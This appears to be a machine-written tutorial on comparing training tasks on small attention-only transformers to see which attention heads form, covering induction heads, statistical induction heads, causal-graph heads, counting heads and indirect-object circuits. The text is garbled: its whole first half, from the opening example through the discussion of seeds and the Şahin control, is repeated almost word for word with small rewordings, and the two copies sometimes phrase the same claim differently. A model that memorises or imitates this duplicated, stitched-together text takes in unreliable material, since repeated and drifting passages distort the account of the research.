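# Comparing training tasks on a fixed small transformer to find which attention heads each task produces

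## What the comparison can show, and the attention heads it looks for

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) and predicts the next one. Suppose a researcher trains the same two-layer transformer twice, starting from identical weights. In the first run, each training sequence is a string of random symbols followed by an exact repeat of that string. In the second run, the symbols are random all the way through. The first model can predict the second half of a sequence very well by finding where the current symbol appeared before and predicting whatever followed it. This method doesn't help the second model, because the earlier symbols in its data carry no information about the later ones. An induction head, the component that carries out this find-and-copy step, therefore improves predictions only in the first run.

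This kind of experiment, a training-data contrast, trains one architecture on data sets that differ in a chosen property and compares the circuits that form. Each data set, together with all the models trained on it, is a condition. Analyzing a single trained model can show which components it has, and a contrast can also show which of them are there because of the data.

### Inside an attention-only transformer

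At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, but nobody specifies which components should form.

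Each position in the sequence has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token there. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because layer two can use whatever layer one adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

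Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head first scores every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

The first vector in this product is the query and the second is the key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

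output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

A head's W_Q and W_K matrices affect only where it attends, and together they form its QK circuit. Its W_V and W_O matrices determine what it writes once it attends somewhere, and they form its OV circuit. Two heads can therefore attend to the same token and have opposite effects on the prediction.

A standard transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models, which have no MLPs. If the attention weights are held fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the input tokens (setting aside a normalisation step), so a researcher can trace each head's contribution by multiplying matrices. But MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and a result about attention-only models doesn't show what the MLPs would do.

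### The heads a contrast looks for

One example, the sequence A B … X A, is enough to separate the main types of head by what each does at the final A.

| Type of head | Where it attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | X, the position just before | The identity of X, for later layers to use |
| Duplicate-token head | The earlier A | A record that A has occurred before, or where |
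| Induction head | B, the token after the earlier A | A higher probability for B |
| Copy-suppression head | A token the model might otherwise predict, such as B | A lower probability for that token |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an induction head by its behavior on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head cannot qualify by attending to words that merely tend to follow the current one.

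Both halves of the definition matter. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with much of the incentive to copy removed and examined the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching. Six of them lowered the logit of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in an ordinarily trained model. Judged by attention patterns alone, those six would count as induction heads, but they behave more like copy-suppression heads.

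Attention weights also mislead because they must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no position is useful. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the first token when the current token has not occurred earlier, and that the vectors they take from such positions are small. A position that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink. Heavy attention to the first token usually means the head is idle.

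### The induction circuit, step by step

An induction head depends on another attention head. Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20.

In layer one, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6, it attends to position 5 and adds the information that the previous token was A to the residual stream. The vector at position 6 now encodes both its own token, B, and the previous token, A, in separate directions.

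In layer two, the induction head forms its query at position 20 from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the directions the layer-one head wrote to, so the key at position 6 encodes A and matches the query. The key at position 5 does not match, even though the token there is A, because it encodes the token at position 4. The head therefore attends to position 6, where its OV circuit reads the token B and raises B's logit for the next token.

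Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. They found it in the weights of a two-layer model, where a single head in layer one supplied input to the induction heads and most other heads took no part in composition. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used a simpler setting, with one head per layer and a task of recalling an item's label. Both steps are visible in the trained weights. In the first layer, the largest entries link each position to the one before it, and in the second, they link the current token to the token that the first layer retrieved.

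Ablation, which means replacing a head's output with zero or an average to see what the model loses, also provides causal evidence for the division of labour. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a form of ablation that removed the direct path from the layer-one heads to the output but left layer two's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the layer-one heads had helped the predictions directly, but by the end almost all of their contribution went through layer two.

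Some models produce induction behaviour with a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this circuit, the first head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does, and copies its position. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This only works if the architecture adds position information to the residual stream, which Olsson and colleagues' own models did not do. A researcher who finds induction behaviour but no previous-token head should check for this circuit before concluding that something is wrong.

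### Why one layer falls short

In a one-layer model, the keys come straight from the token embeddings. The attention score between the final A and the B at position 6 depends only on those two tokens and their positions, so it is the same in "A B … A" as in "C B … A", although only the first sequence gives a reason to predict B. The head could attend to the earlier A instead, but its OV circuit could then copy only A, because that position holds no information about the token that follows it.

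One-layer models learn a large collection of skip-trigrams instead of induction. These are rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and the current token is that one, raise the probability of a third". Elhage and colleagues showed that learning correct rules can make a head learn incorrect ones too. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because its QK and OV circuits cannot jointly represent a three-way dependence.

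Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of precision solves the task on sequences of length n, then h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice must send a single message without knowing which. Her message must have at least as many bits as the string. Sanford and colleagues interleave Alice's bits with markers for Bob's choice, so that solving the induction task at the last position gives Bob his answer. Each head in a one-layer transformer combines Alice's tokens into one weighted average, so she could send Bob just that average and its total weight for each head. If the transformer were too small, this message would be shorter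 than the string, which is impossible. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with one head per layer, fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The theorem describes how the required model size grows with context length, and its bound is loose at the sizes people train. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, width and precision is about 147,000, compared with a context of 8,192 tokens, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution. The reasons to doubt one at these sizes are the argument about keys and the training results, in which their one-layer models never formed induction heads.

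### What a contrast estimates

A training run is a procedure with four inputs, and the trained model is its output:

model = F(architecture, data, optimiser, seed)

Here "optimiser" covers the whole training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. The seed is the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the data. Let m be some measurement on the finished model, such as the highest prefix-matching score of any head (a head's average attention, on a random sequence shown twice, to the token that followed the current token the first time). With architecture a, recipe o and seed s held fixed, the effect of replacing data set D₀ with D₁ is

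effect(s) = m(F(a, D₁, o, s)) − m(F(a, D₀, o, s))

Only the data change between the two terms, so any difference between them must come from the data or from numerical noise. Models also vary with the seed, so a contrast averages this difference over several seeds.

Two recent experiments come close to the contrast in the opening paragraph, though on natural text. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a small language model and varied the weight given to tokens that fit an induction pattern, with four seeds for each weighting. Lowering the weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while raising it made them form sooner and score higher. Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters and excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128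 heads passed 80% prefix matching at some point in training, compared with one head in the altered model.

Leaving out the copyable tokens also meant training on about a third fewer tokens, which might have weakened the heads by itself. So Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the one trained without the copyable tokens. I give that control a good deal of weight, even though the main comparison uses one seed.

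## What the comparison can show, and the attention heads it looks for

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) and predicts the next one. Suppose a researcher trains the same two-layer transformer twice, starting from identical weights. In the first run, each training sequence is a string of random symbols followed by an exact repeat of that string. In the second run, the symbols are random throughout. The first model can predict the second half of a sequence very well by finding where the current symbol appeared before and copying whatever followed it. No such method helps the second model, because the earlier symbols in its data carry no information about the later ones. Only the first run rewards an induction head, the component that carries out this find-and-copy step.

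This kind of experiment, a training-data contrast, trains one architecture on data sets that differ in a chosen property and compares the circuits that form. A condition is one data set and all the models trained on it. Analyzing a single trained model can show which components it has, while a contrast can also show which of them are there because of the data.

### Inside an attention-only transformer

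At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, without anyone specifying which components should form.

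Each position in the sequence has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token there. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because whatever layer one adds to it remains available to layer two. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

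Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head first scores every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

The first vector in this product is the query and the second is the key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

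output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The matrices W_Q and W_K affect only where a head attends, and together they make up its QK circuit. W_V and W_O determine what the head writes once it attends to a token, and they make up its OV circuit. Two heads can therefore attend to the same token and have opposite effects on the prediction.

A standard transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs and studied attention-only models. With the attention weights held fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the input tokens (setting aside a normalisation step), so a researcher can trace each head's contribution by multiplying matrices. But MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and a result about attention-only models doesn't show what the MLPs would do.

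### The heads a contrast looks for

The main types of attention head each do something different at the final A in the sequence A B … X A.

| Type of head | Where it attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | X, the position just before | The identity of X, for later layers to use |
| Duplicate-token head | The earlier A | A record that A has occurred before, or where |
| Induction head | B, the token after the earlier A | A higher probability for B |
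| Copy-suppression head | A token the model might otherwise predict, such as B | A lower probability for that token |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an induction head by two properties, tested on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head cannot pass by attending to words that tend to follow the current one.

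Both halves of the definition matter. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a language model with much of the incentive to copy removed and examined the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching. Six of them lowered the logit of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in an ordinarily trained model. Judged by attention patterns alone, those six would count as induction heads, but they behave more like copy-suppression heads.

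Attention weights also mislead because they must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend somewhere. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the first token when the current token has no earlier occurrence, and that the vectors a head reads from such default positions are small. A position that collects attention this way is called an attention sink. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore often a sign that the head is inactive.

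### The induction circuit, step by step

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20.

In layer one, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6, it attends to position 5 and adds the information that the previous token was A to the residual stream. The vector at position 6 then encodes the current token, B, and the previous token, A, in separate directions.

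In layer two, the induction head forms its query at position 20 from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the directions the layer-one head wrote to, so the key at position 6 encodes A and matches the query. The key at position 5 does not match, even though the token there is A, because it encodes the token at position 4. The head therefore attends to position 6, and its OV circuit reads the token there, B, and raises B's logit for the next token.

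Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's keys. They found it in the weights of a two-layer model, where a single layer-one head fed the induction heads and most other heads took no part in composition. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used an even simpler setting, with one head per layer and a task of recalling an item's label. Both steps are visible in the trained weights. In the first layer, the largest entries link each position to the one before it, and in the second, they link the current token to the token that the first layer retrieved.

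Causal evidence also supports the division of labour. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the direct path from the layer-one heads to the output while keeping layer two's attention patterns and values unchanged. This is a form of ablation, which means replacing a head's output with zero or an average value to see what the model loses. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training the layer-one heads had helped the predictions directly, but by the end almost everything they contributed went through layer two.

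Some models produce induction behaviour without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit that does this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its first head attends to earlier occurrences of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does, and copies their position. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only if the architecture adds position information to the residual stream, which their own models did not do. A researcher who finds induction behaviour but no previous-token head should check for this circuit before concluding that something is wrong.

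### Why one layer falls short

In a one-layer model, the keys come directly from the token embeddings, so the score between the final A and the B at position 6 depends only on those two tokens and their positions. The score is the same in "A B … A" as in "C B … A", although only the first sequence gives a reason to predict B. The head could attend to the earlier A instead, but then its OV circuit could copy only A. Neither position alone contains the information that B came after A.

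One-layer models learn a large collection of skip-trigrams instead of induction. These are rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and the current token is that one, raise the probability of a third". Elhage and colleagues showed that these rules are imprecise. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because its QK and OV circuits cannot jointly represent a three-way dependence.

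Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of precision solves the task on sequences of length n, then the product h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds a string of bits, Bob wants one of them, and Alice must send a single message without knowing which. Her message needs at least as many bits as the string. Sanford and colleagues interleave Alice's bits with markers for Bob's choice, so that solving the induction task at the last position gives Bob his answer. Each head in a one-layer transformer combines all of Alice's tokens into one weighted average, so she could send Bob just that average and its total weight for each head. If the transformer were too small, this message would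 be shorter than the string, which is impossible. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with one head per layer, fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The theorem describes how a one-layer model must grow with context length, and its bound is loose at the sizes people train. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, width and bits is about 147,000, well above the context length of 8,192 tokens, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution. The case against one layer at these sizes rests on the argument about keys and on the training results, in which their one-layer models never formed induction heads.

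### What a contrast estimates

A training run is a procedure with four inputs, and the trained model is its output:

model = F(architecture, data, optimiser, seed)

Here "optimiser" covers the whole training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. The seed is the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the data. Let m be some measurement on the finished model, such as the highest prefix-matching score of any head (a head's average attention, on a random sequence shown twice, to the token that followed the current token the first time). With architecture a, recipe o and seed s held fixed, the effect of replacing data set D₀ with D₁ is

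effect(s) = m(F(a, D₁, o, s)) − m(F(a, D₀, o, s))

The two terms differ only in their data, so any difference between them must come from the data or from numerical noise. Models trained from different seeds also differ from one another, so a contrast averages this difference over several seeds.

Two experiments come close to the contrast in the opening paragraph, but they used language models and changed how much each token counted in training. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, re-weighted the tokens that fit an induction pattern, with four seeds for each weighting. Weighting those tokens down almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weighting them up made the heads form sooner and score higher. Şahin and colleagues trained billion-parameter models and excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier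 matching pair. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads passed 80% prefix matching at some point in training, compared with only one in the altered model.

Leaving out the copyable tokens also meant that the model learned from about a third fewer tokens, which might have weakened the heads by itself. So Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model that ignored the copyable tokens. This control makes the result much more convincing, even though the main comparison used only one seed.

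A contrast like this supports a causal claim about one architecture under one training recipe. It does not establish that the task always needs the head, because details of the data can change which heads the same nominal task favours. In the opening example, if the repeated string always has the same length, a head can ignore the symbols and copy from a fixed distance back. This positional shortcut solves the task without induction. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes both copying by position and copying by matching content, and its results suggest that models trained on less repetitive data rely more on matching content.

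For the same reason, the description of the data has to be exact. "Repetition" in the opening example means repetition within a sequence. Showing a model the same training sequences many times is different and can have the opposite effect. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that this repetition damaged induction heads, and that in one two-layer model a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

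An effect in a two-layer model also may not carry over to larger ones. Large models form induction heads, but they also have room for many other combinations of heads. Olsson and colleagues call this the most compelling alternative to their own account of large models, and they rate their evidence for that account as mainly correlational. If a head is missing, training may have stopped too early. In their models, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, so a researcher who had stopped at 2 billion would have concluded that the data did not produce them.

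### Holding the data fixed and changing the architecture

Olsson and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They kept the training data the same, down to the order of the examples, and altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. If the obstacle in a one-layer model is that a key cannot depend on the preceding token, then supplying that dependence directly should remove it. In their "smeared key" models, each head h has one extra trainable number αʰ, and the key at position j becomes a blend of two keys:

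new kⱼ = σ(αʰ) kⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁

The function σ maps αʰ to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(αʰ) is near 1, the head is ordinary. As σ(αʰ) falls, the key at B carries more information about the A before it, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a sequence than at the 50th. In standard models with two or more layers, this difference jumps from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) during the same period of training in which induction heads form. Standard one-layer models never make the jump. With smeared keys, one-layer models did make it, and two-layer models made it earlier than standard ones. This is good evidence that the standard one-layer models needed access to the preceding token rather than more depth in general, but it is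 narrow evidence because each model was trained only once. The summary of the result also refers to "two-layer and larger" models, but the smeared-key models listed have only one or two layers.

An architectural change can also make induction heads less useful. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a separate output component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without it, using the same data and hyperparameters. On a random sequence shown twice, 128 tokens in all, the standard models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified ones had 4, yet the modified models copied better. The data rewarded copying equally in both cases, but the modified models relied less on attention heads to do it.

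In the notation above, these experiments vary a and hold the data fixed. They show why the result of a training-data contrast depends on the architecture. In ordinary one-layer models, the opening contrast would probably show that repetition has no effect on induction heads, but in one-layer models with smeared keys, the same training sequences should produce the effect.

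## Working out which heads a task calls for before training

A trained transformer contains many attention patterns, so it is easy to find one after training that seems to suit the task. A prediction written down before training can turn out wrong, so a match is evidence. Making the prediction requires only a sample sequence and some reasoning about what a head can compute.

### Three questions about a task

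The first step is to identify which earlier positions hold the information the model needs to predict the next token at a given position. That information is sometimes in one position and sometimes spread across all of them.

The next question is whether a head can find that position by its place in the sequence or only by its content. If the needed token is always three positions back, the head can find it whatever the tokens are, but if the distance varies, the head has to match on content.

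The last question is how many steps the search takes. A first-layer head can look for a particular token, but looking for "the token that came after an A" takes a second layer. Counting the steps gives a circuit that is sufficient but not always the smallest, as the indirect-object task below shows.

A useful prediction specifies a head's layer, its attention pattern on a specific sequence, its effect on the logits and the expected drop in accuracy when it is ablated. It should do the same for at least one rival solution and include a sequence on which the two solutions would behave differently. Each solution has a loss floor, the lowest average loss it can reach on the data, which helps to identify the solution a model is using.

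The task needs an exact definition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer circuits, notes that induction has several variants with slightly different solutions. For example, if A has occurred four times, the model might have to copy what followed the latest A or average over what followed all four.

| Task | Sample sequence and answer | Smallest sufficient circuit | Rival solution |
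|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a fixed distance | 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 → 4 | One layer, with one head that attends three positions back | A previous-token head and an induction head |
| Item-label recall | k 3 f 8 d 1 f → 8 | Two layers, with a previous-token head and then an induction head | Memorised pairs, if the same pairs recur across sequences |
| Markov chain with a new transition table for each sequence | 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1 → most likely 2 | Two layers, with a previous-token head and then a statistical induction head | Predicting from how often each token has occurred |
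| Hidden causal graph | b c c a a c → most likely a | Two layers, with a head that attends to each position's parent and then a matching head | An ordinary induction circuit |
| Counting | 0 2 1 1 0 1 = → 4, meaning more 1s than 0s | One layer, with one head that averages over the 0s and 1s | Two heads that count the 0s and the 1s separately |

### Fixed distances and item-label pairs

In the first task, a block of four symbols repeats, so the positional shortcut works. One head in one layer can copy from three positions back if the architecture gives heads position information. An induction circuit also works as long as no symbol occurs twice in a block. The two solutions give different predictions for a block such as 7 2 7 4. After 7 2 7 4 7 2 7, the positional head predicts 4. An induction head matches all three earlier 7s, which were followed by 2, 4 and 2, so it favours 2.

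In item-label recall, the answer can be anywhere earlier in the sequence. In k 3 f 8 d 1 f, for example, it is 8, the label that followed the earlier f. Finding it takes the two steps of the induction circuit, which Muşat and colleagues saw in the weights of a model trained on this task. They proved that training a simplified version of the model can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. Only three of these grew large, one for each link in the induction circuit: attending from label to item, matching the query to the copied item, and writing out the label. Training those three alone produced almost the same loss curve.

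If 8 follows f in every training sequence, the model can memorise that pair in its weights and predict 8 from the current token, without attending to earlier positions. Choosing new random pairings for each sequence prevents this.

### Markov chains and statistical induction heads

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next token depends only on the current one, and a transition table lists these probabilities. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a new random table for every training sequence, usually with two or three possible tokens. Memorising old tables doesn't help with a new one, so the model has to estimate each table from the sequence itself.

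Take the sequence 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1. The current token is 1, and the tokens that followed the four earlier 1s were 2, 2, 3 and 2. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that token j follows token i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the total number of transitions seen from i, and k is the number of possible tokens. The estimate is 1/7 for token 1, 4/7 for token 2 and 2/7 for token 3.

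Two heads can come close to this. The first is an ordinary previous-token head. The second, in layer two, attends equally to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token and averages the tokens there, which gives 3/4 for token 2 and 1/4 for token 3. The result gets closer to the best estimate as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues call the second head a statistical induction head because it outputs a probability for each token instead of one copied token.

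A simpler strategy needs only uniform attention. It ignores order and predicts each token in proportion to how often that token has occurred. In the sample sequence, five of the ten tokens are 1, so this strategy predicts 1 where the induction head predicts 2.

The two-layer models of Edelman and colleagues learned the frequency strategy first and the induction strategy later. Their loss fell quickly to the level of the frequency strategy, stayed there for a long time, and then dropped close to the best possible value. By the end, the attention patterns matched the two-head construction. The loss of one-layer models never made the second drop. When the researchers changed the training data so that token frequencies carried no information, models learned the induction strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. The simpler frequency strategy therefore seems to have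 delayed the induction head.

A researcher who looks too early can also misread the first layer. Shortly before the second drop, that layer's attention favoured positions an odd number of steps back, such as one and three, although only the position one step back is useful.

As *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, this experiment assumes unlimited data. With a limited set of tables, the model can also work out which known table generated the sequence and look up the answer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) fixed K tables over ten tokens before training and drew every sequence from one of them. Their two-layer models with MLPs formed a statistical induction head when K was large and a different circuit when K was small.

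That other circuit also starts with a head that attends to the previous token. The first MLP then turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a code. A second-layer head averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the second MLP uses the average to retrieve the right table. Gibson and colleagues call the second-layer head a task-recognition head. To test this account, they took the averaged code from a sequence generated by table B and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from table A. The model then predicted according to table B.

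Both circuits use a previous-token head, so finding one does not distinguish the two explanations. The attention patterns in the second layer do, because an induction head attends selectively to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, while a task-recognition head spreads its attention widely. Averaging the pair codes preserves information about neighbours only if the codes are nonlinear, and in these models an MLP supplies the nonlinearity, so the list of rival explanations would be different for an attention-only model.

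### Hidden causal graphs

Item-label recall and the Markov task are both special cases of the task in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024). In that task, most positions in the sequence have a "parent", an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the token at the later one. The parents stay the same throughout training, but each sequence has its own transition table. If every position's parent is the one just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. If each label's parent is the item before it and the items have no parents, the task is item-label recall.

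In one of their example graphs, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Position 6 holds a random token, and the model must predict what that token would produce. Suppose the sequence is b c c a a c, so the random token is c. Positions 4 and 5 both have parents that hold c, and both contain a, so a is the best prediction. An ordinary induction head would instead attend to the tokens directly after the earlier c's, which are one c and one a, and weight them equally.

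The sufficient circuit has the same two steps as induction but a different first head. In layer one, a head attends from each position to its parent and copies the parent's token. In layer two, a head attends to every position whose copied token matches the current one. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on several graphs, and the first layer's weights between positions converged to the graph. So when each token depends on the one before it, the first head becomes a previous-token head.

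Their proof also explains why training finds the parents. At the start, the gradient on the attention from position i to position j reflects how much the token at j reveals about the token at i. For the parent p(i), this quantity is exactly a measure of statistical dependence called χ² mutual information. Any other earlier position is related to i only through the parent, so it reveals less:

g(i, j) < g(i, p(i)) for every j other than p(i)

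Attention to the parent grows fastest. A researcher can use this before training by calculating, from the rules that generate the data, which earlier position gives the most information about each token. The guarantee covers a simplified two-layer model, trained one layer at a time, on graphs with at most one parent per position. In experiments, training both layers in the usual way produced the same structure.

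When each position has k parents, Nichani and colleagues' construction uses k first-layer heads, one for each parent, and a second-layer head that matches all k at once. Models trained on tasks with two or three parents per position divided the work the same way. Edelman and colleagues got results consistent with this when each token depended on the previous two. Models with three heads per layer approached the best possible loss, while models with one head per layer did no better than a predictor that uses only one previous token.

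That failure does not show that one head per layer is too few. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an assumption about the model, that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer cannot represent the induction solution when each token depends on four or more predecessors. The proof does not cover the case of two predecessors, so a solution might exist there that training failed to find.

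Some data sets need a separate analysis for each kind of token. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) used examples such as A=110, Z=1, B=111, in which B is always A plus one and Z is unrelated. Several examples with the letters in the same order follow one another. To predict the next letter, the model can copy the order from an earlier example, which calls for induction. To predict the value of B, it has to find the value of A in the current example. They found evidence of both mechanisms in attention maps and in probes of the model's internal vectors. Models needed at least two layers and two heads to succeed.

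### Counting

In a counting task, no single earlier position holds the answer. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer attention-only models on strings of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The model had to output 4 if the string contained more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, ignoring the 2s.

Because attention weights sum to one, a head outputs a weighted average. If the head gives 0s and 1s similar attention and 2s almost none, this average depends on the proportion of 1s among the 0s and 1s, and comparing it with a threshold gives the answer. One head with a single internal dimension is enough, and Zsámboki and colleagues wrote out weights for such a head. An obvious alternative uses one head to count 0s and another to count 1s, and the output layer compares the counts.

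The main experiments used 16 heads and a width of 32. Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output. About half of the heads gave at least 98% accuracy on their own, and about 40% were close to chance. Pairs of heads seldom did much better than the better head alone, which is evidence against the division into a 0-counter and a 1-counter.

Ablation gives a very different result. When Zsámboki and colleagues kept one head, set the others to zero and used the model's own output layer, nearly every head scored 50%, and full accuracy required all 16. The output layer also has to predict an end marker after the answer, and it gives individual heads strong biases that cancel only when added together. The ablation therefore shows which heads this output layer depends on, while the classifier shows which heads have computed the count. A prediction of "one counting head"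 needs to specify whether only one head computes the count or the output layer depends on only one head.

The task of counting each token's occurrences also has more than one possible solution. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) constructs one in which attention compares every pair of tokens and another that relies on a stored inventory of token types. Zsámboki and colleagues note that these constructions do not establish that trained models use either solution.

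### A smaller circuit for indirect objects

Indirect object identification is a standard test case in research on circuits. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does this with several classes of heads working in sequence across layers. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task to see whether it needs such a complex circuit.

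Each sequence has a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a separator. The model must then output the name that was not repeated. For example, it should output A after A B B, and B after A B A. With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. The models had a vocabulary of eight tokens, a width of eight and no MLPs or normalisation.

The task can be solved in one layer, although the obvious way of counting steps suggests two, with one head to detect the repeated name and a later one to attend to the other name. Suppose heads find names only by position and treat all names alike. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be one head's attention to the three names, and let v be the change in a name's logit for each unit of attention it receives.

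- In A B B, the head adds v·w₁ to A and v·(w₂ + w₃) to B.
- In A B A, it adds v·w₂ to B and v·(w₁ + w₃) to A.

If v is positive, getting both right requires w₁ > w₂ + w₃ and w₂ > w₁ + w₃. Adding the two gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible. If v is negative, equal attention scores the unrepeated name above the repeated one, but the four names missing from the sequence score higher than both.

A second head removes the conflict. The first head can divide its attention between the first two names and raise each name's score by p/2, while the second attends to the third name and lowers its score by q. The unrepeated name then scores p/2, the repeated name p/2 − q, and every missing name 0, so the unrepeated name has the highest score for any positive p and q.

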